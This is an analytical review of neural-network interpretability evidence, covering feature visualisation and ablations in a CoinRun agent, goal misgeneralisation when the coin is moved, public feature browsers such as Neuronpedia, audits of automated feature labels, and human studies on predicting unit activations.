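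Others had run into similar trouble with agents that play Atari games. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried the usual regularisers and still got images that looked nothing like the games. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made an image for the first output neuron of an agent trained with the Rainbow algorithm, and it seemed to show a submarine and the seabed. But they saw nothing like this in the outputs of an agent trained with the older DQN algorithm.

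Hilton and colleagues suspect that CoinRun requires little visual ability. A network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small configuration of pixels, because nothing else in the game contains it. Such a shortcut works on the game's images but behaves unpredictably on the much larger set of images that activation maximisation can produce. This seems plausible, although retraining with random artwork, which should have made shortcuts less useful, didn't help.

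Rupprecht and colleagues got recognisable pictures by using a learned prior, a generator of game screens. They printed four random samples for each of many games, all with the same settings, which is a good way to avoid selection. But they also report reasonable images for *Montezuma's Revenge*, which their agent had failed to learn. The generator can evidently produce a sensible screen whatever the agent has learned, so the quality of the picture is not evidence about the agent.

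Their better evidence is a prediction that they tested. They trained a driving agent among careful pedestrians and generated 16 situations in which the agent expected a low reward. None showed the car about to hit a person, so they guessed that the agent had not learned to avoid people. When they tested the agent among pedestrians who crossed without looking, it ran them over.

### Dataset examples and the interface

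Hilton and colleagues used dataset examples because synthetic images had failed. They sampled a few thousand screens from the agent's play and recorded the activations of layer 2b, the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. This gave a table with a row for every position on every screen and a column for every channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate each row as a sum of a few recurring patterns, with no negative amounts. Each pattern is a direction, and they printed the patches of screen that activated it most. They labelled each direction by hand, for example "Coin" or "Left edge of box", and put a question mark after one label.

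Since a direction with a clear meaning may still matter little to the agent, the team preferred to factorise each activation's contribution to the value. If F(a) is the value as a function of the layer's activations a, the contribution of activation i is

aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

The formula raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up how much the value changes because of activation i. The contributions of all the activations sum exactly to F(a) − F(0). Most of the resulting directions were close to a single channel.

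The interface plays back a level with a coloured overlay for each feature. One panel shows where the feature raises the value ("good news") and another shows where it lowers the value ("bad news"). Readers can step through the level and check the labels. In one frame, the value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mostly because the crouching agent had activated the buzzsaw feature. The team found these frames by filtering for steps where the outcome differed unusually from the network's prediction, a rule others could apply.

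The team chose other examples by hand and said so. They used the word "cherry-picked" for three analysed failures, for an observation that illustrates the overlay, and for the levels in their videos of edited agents. Distill's reviewers scored articles on "scientific hygiene" and on how critically they evaluated their own limitations, which may have encouraged this disclosure. However, the team says they could "usually" understand the failures they looked at and doesn't give a count. The agent failed 73 of 10,000 test levels, so they could have drawn 20 of those failures at random and reported how many they could explain.

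The team also made two selections before the analysis began. They used five convolutional layers instead of twelve to make the network easier to interpret, and they concentrated on layer 2b because interpretable features were much harder to find in the other layers. The results therefore describe a network and a layer that were both chosen for interpretability. The team disclosed both choices and released interfaces for the other layers.

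### Blinding the agent to one object

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recommends checking features with controlled interventions as well as top examples. Hilton and colleagues had done this by editing weights. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix

P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by P, so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw signal. Since v was close to a single channel, this nearly amounts to cutting that channel's outgoing connections. They made a second edited agent in the same way, using the feature for enemies moving left.

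If the labels are right, each edit should increase deaths from one kind of object without changing deaths from the others. The team ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had hit when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
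| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Unedited, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Buzzsaw failures rose from 37 levels to 1,276, and other failures barely changed. The two edits also act as controls for each other. There were only 36 buzzsaw failures after the enemy feature was removed, which suggests that damage to layer 2b doesn't in itself make the agent worse at avoiding buzzsaws. The enemy edit was a little less precise, because collisions with right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97, too large an increase to be chance. The team notes that enemies can change direction, so an agent that fails to detect one moving left may hit it after it turns.

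These results are much stronger evidence than the patches alone. They meet the third of Leavitt and Morcos's four levels, which requires that removing a feature harms performance. They also partly meet the fourth, because the team could predict the kind of harm.

The last row of the table shows how complete the explanation is. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them. This is what total blindness looks like. It is well below 100 per cent, presumably because some levels have few buzzsaws and the agent jumps over others by luck. The edit moved the agent only part of the way there:

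(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) ≈ 0.39

Removing the feature added about 39 per cent as many failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50 per cent at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The team concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Without the comparison to invisible buzzsaws, a reader would have seen a 34-fold increase in failures and might have assumed that the team had found the whole mechanism. The article gives no such comparison for the enemy edit, so it is unknown how completely that edit blinded the agent to enemies.

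The team's list of directions includes "Buzzsaw obstacle" and also "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", which may be one of the other routes. Hilton later discussed a feature with the second label in a comment on a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021). All its dataset examples contain buzzsaws, but anyone who uses the interface can see that it also responds to many platforms without them. If the network gets some of its information about buzzsaws from a feature that also detects platforms, removing that information would make the agent worse at landing on platforms. This would explain why the repeated edits stalled, although the team did not test it.

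### What the agent does when the coin moves

The interface also has a feature for coins, which usually raises the value, but this does not show that the agent is looking for the coin. jbkjr and Langosco trained agents on ordinary levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents ran past the coin to the far end of the level. When they tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, it did the same.

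Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied their own agent more fully in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compared the agent's value output on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although its value output was highest just before the wall.

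The coin is always next to the end wall in the training levels, so a network can predict success equally well from either. Hilton and colleagues had described this problem in general terms. If the value should rise by 2 per cent when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its output on the training levels would be much the same, but the overlay would look quite different. After the later experiments, Hilton wrote that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

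An edit that removed the coin feature would probably not have revealed this. An agent that runs to the right anyway will collect the coin at the end whether or not it detects it, so it would fail ordinary levels about as often as before, and a researcher could easily have attributed that to a second coin detector. Only levels that separate the coin from the wall can settle the question. Researchers could run that test on the original network because Hilton and colleagues had released its weights. *200 COP in MI*, a list of research problems in interpretability, includes the harder task of predicting such behaviour from the network's features before anyone moves the coin.

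### Two raters and fourteen networks

Hilton and colleagues also proposed a "diversity hypothesis", that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the placement of objects but has little variety in its artwork, which would explain why they found features for objects and little else.

They tested this by training two networks at each of seven training-set sizes, from 100 levels to 100,000. Two researchers independently judged the eight features in each network's interface, without being told how many levels the network had trained on. They looked at whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table gives the share of features that each researcher (R1 and R2) judged interpretable, and the average share of new levels that the two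 networks completed.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Network 1, R1 | Network 1, R2 | Network 2, R1 | Network 2, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 52.5% | 8.75% | 15% | 3.75% |
| 300 | 67% | 22.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% | 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 11.25% | 10% | 15% | 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 45% | 26.25% | 23.75% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 90% | 56.25% | 53.75% | 72.5% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 83.75% |
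| 100,000 | 99% | 91.25% | 70% | 96.25% | 77.5% |

The researchers often disagreed. For the first network trained on 100 levels, one judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. Over all 14 networks, their ratings differed by an average of 17 percentage points. A difference in leniency does not fully explain this, because they also ranked some pairs of networks in opposite orders. At 3,000 levels, R1 thought the first network much more interpretable than the second, and R2 thought the opposite. The same happened at 10,000 and 30,000 levels. With three reversals in seven comparisons, the ratings are little better than chance at distinguishing two networks of the same training size.

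The overall trend is still clear. The average rises from 20 per cent at 100 levels to 84 per cent at 100,000, and every rating for 30,000 levels or more is higher than every rating for 1,000 or fewer. Repetition lets a reader see both the trend and the noise. If the team had published only R1's ratings of the first set of networks, interpretability would have seemed to fall sharply between 100 and 1,000 levels before rising again, whereas R2's ratings of the second set rise steadily until 30,000. The number of repeats needed is a statistical question, as it is for any method with random seeds.

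The researchers admit that the blinding was imperfect. A network trained on few levels can memorise how long each one takes, and its value estimate then rises smoothly, which they could recognise. They also admit that they found the rating tedious and stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Stopping at a favourable moment exaggerates effects. For example, in ten tosses of a fair coin, heads will lead tails by at least two at some point 55 per cent of the time, but will lead by that much after the tenth toss only 38 per cent of the time. Early stopping is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 60 points, but it could affect the shape of the curve. The researchers call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

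The scoring rule is a more serious problem, in my reading of what it rewards, than either of these.

The researchers marked a feature down if its effect on the value did not make sense. For example, they held that background objects should not matter. But a network that has memorised 100 levels may well use the background to identify the agent's location. A feature that reliably detects one background object would then score badly even if its label were accurate. The scoring method therefore produces part of the link between interpretability and good play on new levels.

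A stricter version would score the two criteria separately and fix the number of ratings in advance. The raters would be outsiders who did not know the hypothesis and could not see the value graphs. The team would also mix in some interfaces from untrained networks, without telling the raters, to measure how often they call a meaningless feature interpretable.

Edits could replace much of the judgement. For each feature, a rater would look at the interface and write down which of the four causes of failure will increase most when the team removes the feature, or that none will. The team would then make the edit and count the failures from each cause. Guessing would be the baseline. A feature that detects a background object could score as well as one that detects buzzsaws if the rater predicted its effect. The weights of the networks trained on different numbers of levels are public. Each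 edit requires only a projection and another 10,000 levels of play, so a computer would do most of the tedious work.

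## Public browsers that show every feature

Hilton and colleagues published interfaces that let readers view features they do not discuss in their CoinRun article. Other researchers have gone further and put a page online for every unit they studied. Authors still choose which pictures to print, but anyone can look up the others. How well this guards against selective reporting depends on what the pages show and whether anyone reads them.

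### From a webcam to fifty million features

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced an open-source program that readers could run on their own computers. It showed how every channel of an image classifier, a close copy of AlexNet, responded to live webcam video. When the reader selected a channel, the program also displayed nine synthetic images and the nine training images that activated that channel most.

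The webcam revealed responses that were not apparent from the nine training images. One channel whose top images showed dog faces also responded to flowers on a blanket, and another whose top images were all human faces also responded to a cat's face. Readers who control the input can test ideas that the author didn't think of or chose not to report.

In 2020, OpenAI's *Microscope* let readers browse features without installing anything. The website covered every significant neuron of eight vision models, including GoogLeNet (the announcement also gives the number as nine). According to InfoQ (2020), it showed synthetic images, dataset examples and plots of how units responded to families of synthetic images. Producing such a collection can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, so few readers would have made their own. Each neuron had its own link, so if a researcher claimed that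 unit 447 in layer 4c detects cars, a reader could look at that unit within seconds.

OpenAI's announcement of Microscope is still online, but links to the tool in papers from that time are useful only while it runs. A newer playground by Youngjin Shin, also called *Feature Visualization*, covers more than 1,500 GoogLeNet units. In *Interactive Visual Feature Search*, Ulrich and Fong (2022) argue that researchers seldom use tools like Microscope because each works only for a few preselected models and takes a lot of effort to adapt to a new one.

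The best-known browser for a language model came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They published pages for all the features in 90 dictionaries, which the paper still links to. The dictionary they studied most has 4,096 features. A second view shows every feature active on each word of 25 sample texts.

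Neuronpedia does the same for many models. Johnny Lin created it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Lin (2025) explains in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that anyone can now host a copy of the site with its data, so the pages no longer depend on one organisation. The site is active and lists about forty language models, including recent ones from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Readers can search more than 50 million features. The site lists no Claude models or models behind ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the systems that most people use.

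### How a feature page is built

Anthropic's pages became the template for Neuronpedia's. The autoencoder approximates the model's activations x, for each token (a word or piece of a word), as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation, and b is a constant. A program runs a large amount of text through the model, records fᵢ(x) at every token, and builds the page from these records. The page shows the passages with the highest activations first. Below them are passages from lower bands of activation, spaced evenly between zero and the maximum. A histogram shows how often each level of activation occurs.

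The rest of the page shows the feature's effect on the output. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Multiplying dᵢ by the model's output weights gives the approximate change in each score when the feature is active, and the page lists the tokens whose scores rise most. Anthropic's pages also show the effect of subtracting fᵢ(x) · dᵢ from x and running the rest of the model. If a token then becomes harder to predict, the feature was helping to predict it.

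This second half is a useful check on the first because the autoencoder learns only from activations, not from their effects. If a feature is active on Arabic text and also makes Arabic characters more likely, the autoencoder's training can't have forced that match.

Several display choices can still mislead, including showing the strongest examples first. Arabic script makes up 98 per cent of the tokens on which Anthropic's Arabic feature is strongly active, but only 25 per cent of those on which it is barely active, and 81 per cent overall. Showing examples from evenly spaced activation bands helps, but it doesn't show how rare strong activations are, so the reader also has to check the histogram.

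The length of the excerpts matters too. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, cropped examples to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. Many features then stopped responding to their own examples, which means they depended on text outside the crop. If a page shows only short excerpts, readers may find a pattern in the wrong words.

A list of promoted tokens can also overstate a feature's effect. Bricken and colleagues point out that the changes may be too small to matter, or that the feature may be active only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely. They ruled out both possibilities for the features they studied closely by removing those features and measuring the result, but readers can't rule them out from a page that shows only the list.

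### Random samples, and the word "random"

Bricken and colleagues analysed four features in detail, for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as text). They say they cherry-picked these because simple rules can identify the matching text. To assess typical features, they drew a random set of features and neurons, which co-author Adam Jermyn rated blind.

Jermyn scored 412 activation bands, sampled evenly across the whole range, from 162 features and neurons. For each one, he wrote an interpretation using the examples and the promoted tokens. He then awarded up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

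The score of 12 may be somewhat too high. Jermyn helped write the scoring rules and may have been able to tell features from neurons by how the pages looked. He also judged each interpretation on the same examples that had suggested it, so a high score means that the interpretation fits those examples, not that it predicts new activations. The team had also already excluded 460 of the 4,096 features (11 per cent), of which 168 were never active and 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. They disclose this, and say elsewhere that almost none of the very rare features are interpretable. Even so, these problems would have to be severe to explain the whole gap between 12 and 0.

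Readers can repeat Jermyn's exercise themselves, as the paper invites them to, because the browser has an option to sort features randomly. They can also browse a control, for which the team shuffled the trained model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the control's features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the team could make little sense of the others. If readers find these features as convincing as the real ones, they have good reason to distrust their impressions.

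Readers have little reason to trust a claim of random selection that they can't check. An April Fools' post by researchers who build feature pages illustrates this by presenting ten supposedly random features and calling the results "highly researcher-independent". One feature responds to writing by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and another to events predicted by *The Simpsons*. The last three respond to criticism of effective altruism (a philanthropic movement), criticism of that criticism, and criticism of that in turn. Even if one feature in a hundred responded to such criticism, a random draw of ten would include three or more only about once in 9,000 tries.

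Readers can easily spot the joke because the selection is so absurd, but they could not have detected the selection from the post if the authors had simply dropped the four dullest of fourteen features. Readers can check a random draw if the authors publish the code and seed and link each feature to its page. It is safer still to announce the seed beforehand or use a rule that leaves no choice, such as taking the first fifty features in the dictionary.

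### Nineteen labels out of fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne used that rule in a recent audit of automatically written explanations. Browsers need such explanations because nobody can label millions of features by hand, and readers usually see the label before the evidence. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested Delphi, a program from the research group EleutherAI that shows a language model some activating examples and asks it to describe the pattern. They compared Delphi's explanations for the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2, a Google language model, with explanations written by people, and found that 19 of Delphi's fell short.

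| Problem | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates a next word related to applications |
| Wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that takes 14 to describe |

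If the first 50 features are like a random sample, the failure rate for the whole dictionary is probably between 25 and 52 per cent. The standard was demanding, and the rate in the sample falls to 32 per cent if the three explanations that were accurate but unclear don't count as failures. The explanations came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might well have noticed the letter "u". But a stronger model would probably still miss the features that are about the output, because Delphi doesn't show it which tokens a feature promotes. The feature's page lists those tokens, which is a good reason to publish it along with the label.

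Automatic scoring of descriptions would not have caught these failures reliably. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent, while a person's fuller description, which included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 per cent.

### Features that stay silent

A feature page shows only examples that activated the feature. Readers can therefore see that a feature for harmful requests also responds to other things, but they can't see the harmful requests it missed. This means the page doesn't show the feature's sensitivity, which Tian and colleagues define as the probability that a feature responds to new text similar to its known examples.

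To measure a feature's sensitivity, they collected 15 examples that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to write ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of those ten texts that activate the feature. They deliberately did not use a written description of the feature, because if it failed to activate on text matching the description, the test could not have shown whether the feature was unreliable or the description was wrong.

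They applied this to an autoencoder for Gemma 2 with about a million features. Most of the features they tested did well. Of 1,347 that an automatic test had rated highly interpretable, 82 (6 per cent) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2 per cent) to a fifth or fewer. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the same work as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which is a large overstatement.

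Tian and colleagues checked whether the new texts were just bad imitations. They mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature with real activating examples and texts written for other features. Raters who did not know the source judged 79 per cent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the known examples, against 83 per cent of the real ones. The failed texts were therefore about as good as real examples, and the features had failed to detect them.

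The 6 per cent figure covers only 2,061 of the 10,000 features that Tian and colleagues sampled. They kept features that had enough examples in 2 million tokens and still responded to at least 90 per cent of their own examples after cropping. This excluded rare features and those that depend on a long context, whose sensitivity is unknown.

Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for autoencoders with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because an algebra feature does. Similarly, in a random set of examples, the Arabic feature failed to activate on the prefix "al-" five times, and each time another Arabic feature was active. A reader who opened only the first feature's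 page would not have learned this. Neuronpedia lets readers run a small version of the sensitivity test by typing in their own text and seeing whether a feature activates.

### Who looks, and who hears about it

Browsers are most useful when a paper makes a claim about a particular unit. A single reader can refute "this feature responds only to Arabic" by finding a counterexample, so a browser can help even if hardly anyone opens it. Authors also have a reason to be careful when they know that readers can check.

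Claims about features in general are much harder to check this way. At one minute per page, 50 million features would take a person about 400 working years. Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an AI agent that investigates features by running experiments, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Investigating all 50 million would cost between $20 million and $85 million. Neuronpedia once ran a game in which players explained neurons, and it collected over 10,000 explanations before Lin's team closed it in early 2024 to concentrate on tools for researchers. Those made up only about one in 5,000 of the more than 50 million explanations on the site by 2025.

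Readers' findings can easily get lost. Readers of the CoinRun article, for example, are unlikely to see Hilton's later comment about the buzzsaw feature, because it is under someone else's forum post. Neuronpedia users can comment on features and share lists of them, but their comments don't correct the claims in the original papers.

A browser can also make selective reporting easier. Suppose that one feature in 100,000 looks striking by luck. A collection of 50 million would then contain about 500 such features, and an author could find them in seconds with a search box. An author who illustrates a claim with a feature found by searching should therefore say so and report how many features the search covered.

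Authors could arrange more of the checking themselves and publish the results alongside the browser. They could choose 100 features by a rule fixed in advance, have an outsider judge each label against the feature's page and some new text, and link every verdict to that page, including verdicts on features that other analyses exclude. A sample of 100 would estimate the share of sound labels to within about 10 percentage points. At five minutes per feature, the judging would take one person about a day.

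## Can people predict a unit's response? The 2021 experiments

A prediction task is stricter than letting readers judge for themselves whether the label on a feature page fits, because a good-looking page can easily persuade them. The participant studies the images for a unit and predicts how it will respond to something new, and the experimenter checks the prediction against the unit's real activation.

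Researchers at the University of Tübingen ran two studies of this kind on the synthetic images of Olah and colleagues. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), presented at a conference in May 2021, tested whether the images help people tell which of two photographs activates a unit more. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), released a month later, used a harder task. It tested whether the images help people tell which part of a photograph causes the activation.

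Both studies used GoogLeNet and followed the published method of Olah and colleagues, and Olah and his co-author Schubert answered technical questions. Badly made images are therefore unlikely to explain the results, although Borowski and colleagues note that settings tuned to each layer might have helped. Each unit was a whole channel, and its activation was averaged over all positions in the image.

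### One trial from start to finish

The participant sits in a darkened room, 60 centimetres from a screen. The screen shows nine reference images on the right that activate a unit strongly, and nine on the left that activate it as little as possible. Two photographs from a collection of 50,000 appear in the middle, one among those that activate the unit most and the other among those that activate it least. The participant chooses the one they think also activates the unit strongly, and clicks 1, 2 or 3 under it to show how confident they are. There is no time limit. After each answer, a green frame marks the correct photograph, so participants can learn as they go.

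The experiment had three conditions. Participants saw synthetic reference images in one, dataset examples in another, and no reference images in the third, where they had only the two photographs in the middle. Those two were always real photographs, because the researchers think people mainly need to know how networks treat real inputs. The researchers took them from opposite ends of the range to give participants the best possible chance, so the accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

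Ten people took part in the main experiment, all of them familiar with this type of network. They judged 45 units in each condition. They were right in 82 ± 4 per cent of trials with synthetic images and 92 ± 2 per cent with dataset examples. The ± figures are two standard errors, roughly a 95 per cent range. Without reference images, participants scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples than with synthetic images.

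A simple model makes these percentages easier to compare. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, so that half of the guesses are right. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 · accuracy − 1

which gives 64 per cent for synthetic images and 84 per cent for dataset examples. The synthetic images were clearly informative. But the researchers had included the dataset examples only as a simple baseline, and the baseline won.

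They repeated the comparison in a follow-up experiment with 23 people and 80 units, and also varied how many reference images participants saw. Zimmermann and colleagues later ran a version online with nine of the original units.

| Experiment | Participants | Synthetic images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 9 strong and 9 weak images | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Follow-up, 9 strong and 9 weak images | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
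| Follow-up, 1 strong image only | 23 | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online version, 9 strong and 9 weak images | 260 | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

Participants were more accurate with dataset examples than with synthetic images in every experiment. The online version is the best evidence, because the team calculated beforehand how many participants they needed to detect an effect half as large as the original, and fixed the rules for excluding careless participants before collecting any data. The size of the benefit from synthetic images is much less certain, since accuracy with them ranged from 65 to 82 per cent in experiments that all used nine images of each kind. Anyone who quotes the 82 per cent should also give the other two figures.

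The single-image row is the most relevant to published work, which often shows one picture per unit. By the formula above, readers who see only that picture would know the answer in about 28 per cent of trials and guess in the rest, even though the two photographs come from opposite ends of the range.

### Hand-picked against random units

The main experiment also tested the effect of selection by comparing randomly drawn units with hand-picked ones. The researchers drew 36 of the 45 units at random, one from each of the four branches (parallel groups of filters) in each of nine layers. The other nine, one per layer, were hand-picked for being easy to interpret. Most came from the highlights in Olah and colleagues' appendix, but the researchers chose the units for the last two layers themselves.

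Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or dataset examples (p = 0.59). Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor issue. In the appendix, however, they report a third test, which combines both kinds of image and finds a significant effect (p = 0.035). They accept that there may be a small effect.

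Their data can't rule out a moderate one either. Ten people judged nine hand-picked units, giving only 90 answers per condition. An accuracy of around 82 per cent then has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, even if all the answers are independent. Nine is also a small sample of the units somebody might pick.

The drop from 82 to 72 per cent between the two laboratory experiments raises the same question, because all the units in the follow-up were random. But hand-picking can explain at most part of the drop. Even if participants in the main experiment had been right every time on the nine hand-picked units, their accuracy on the other 36 would have been

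(0.82 × 45 − 9) / 36 ≈ 0.78

which is still well above 72 per cent. Participants in the follow-up also had less practice with each type of display, which may have contributed.

Participants could predict the units highlighted in *Feature Visualization* only a little better than units drawn at random. This suggests that the paper's choice of units did not greatly exaggerate how useful the images are for this task. The people who picked these units thought them unusually easy to interpret, so the result also suggests that a unit can look easy to interpret without being much easier to predict.

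The comparison also covers only one kind of picking. An author who knows the results for each unit can mislead readers far more. For unit 451 in layer 4d, only four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images, while nine were right with dataset examples. For unit 844 in layer 5b it was the other way round. An author who showed only unit 844 could make synthetic images look far better than dataset examples.

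### Experts and lay participants

Ten of the 23 people in the follow-up were experts, meaning they at least knew this type of network, and the other 13 were lay participants. The lay participants heard a simpler explanation, in which the strongly activating images were a computer program's "favorite images". The researchers had expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with dataset examples, by a similar amount.

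With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. The researchers also divided the experts by how well they knew feature visualisation, from people who had never come across it to people who had used it. Accuracy with synthetic images fell with experience in the main experiment but rose with it in the follow-up. Some of these subgroups contained a single person, so the trends probably mean nothing. There is no sign that people need training to interpret the images, which could have explained the lower scores.

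Participants also rated how well the synthetic images explained a unit's dataset examples, on a scale from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). They rated three hand-picked units, so the ratings should have been favourable. Individual ratings varied widely, and the averages were close to neutral. After the follow-up experiment, the average had risen significantly for only one of the three units. These participants could use the images without finding them especially intuitive, which differs from the situation Leavitt and Morcos worry about, where pictures give people an unjustified feeling of understanding.

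### Right answers without understanding

Participants can answer the forced-choice task correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. The researchers explain on the study's project page that the task comes down to judging which of the two central photographs is more similar to the images on the right. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the images on the right contain dogs, and the central photographs show a dog and a bus. Someone who thinks the unit detects fur, snouts, or pets in general will still correctly choose the dog.

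Participants can also work by elimination. A few said that if one photograph clearly belonged with the weakly activating images, they chose the other. A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that people can beat chance without informative examples of what activates the unit. Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials and were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph, and could not say how they had done it.

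The dataset examples may also have an advantage because they come from the same collection as the photographs in the middle and so are more similar to them. Synthetic images are very different from both. They typically activate a unit about ten times as strongly as the best photographs. When the researchers stopped the program early to match the photographs' activations, the images lost most of their colour contrast and showed almost nothing recognisable.

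Borowski and colleagues reply that synthetic images are supposed to isolate what the unit responds to, because they don't have to look like photographs. If they did isolate it, people should be able to recognise it in a photograph. This is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but it assumes that the task rewards people for isolating the right thing, which it doesn't in the example of the dog and the bus.

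### Covering part of a photograph

On the project page for its second task, the group credits reviewers and other commenters, including Chris Olah, with prompting the design. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues had argued that activation maximisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict what happens when it is removed.

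Zimmermann and colleagues therefore took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies of it, each with one square covered. The square measured 90 by 90 pixels, about 16 per cent of the picture, and had the average colour of the pixels underneath. A program tried every position for the square and chose the one that left the activation lowest for one copy and highest for the other. Participants saw nine reference images, the original photograph and the two copies, and had to say which copy activates the unit more.

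General resemblance is much less useful here, because both copies come from the same photograph. If one square hides a dog's eyes and the other hides its snout, the participant has to know which part of the dog matters, not just that the unit has something to do with dogs. The occlusion task therefore tests causal understanding, at least in the limited sense of predicting the effect of an intervention.

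The intervention is crude because a large square can hide several things at once and adds its own edges. To check whether the squares confused the network, the researchers compared its five most probable labels before and after covering, and the two sets overlapped for 97.8 per cent of images. This is a loose standard, and it tests the network's final answer, whereas the task concerns a unit in the middle of the network.

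The study tested 18 units that the researchers had drawn at random for the earlier experiment, two from each of nine layers. They prepared ten photographs per unit. They recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and included in the analysis 250 who passed five checks set in advance. Each of the 250 saw only one kind of reference image. Two of the study's authors also answered every trial in every condition, to measure the performance of motivated experts.

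| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two expert authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |
| 9 synthetic images | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| 9 dataset examples | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| 5 dataset examples and 4 synthetic images | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| 9 dataset examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |

(The abstract gives 68 per cent for crowd workers with synthetic images, but the results section gives 67.)

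Synthetic images significantly improved accuracy, from 60 to 67 per cent. Combining the two margins of error puts the benefit at 7 ± 5 points, about a sixth of the distance from 60 per cent to a perfect score. Dataset examples helped just as much, with a difference of 0 ± 5 points, so either kind of image could still have a small advantage. The claim in *Feature Visualization* implies that synthetic images should do best in this kind of task, but the experiment showed no sign of that.

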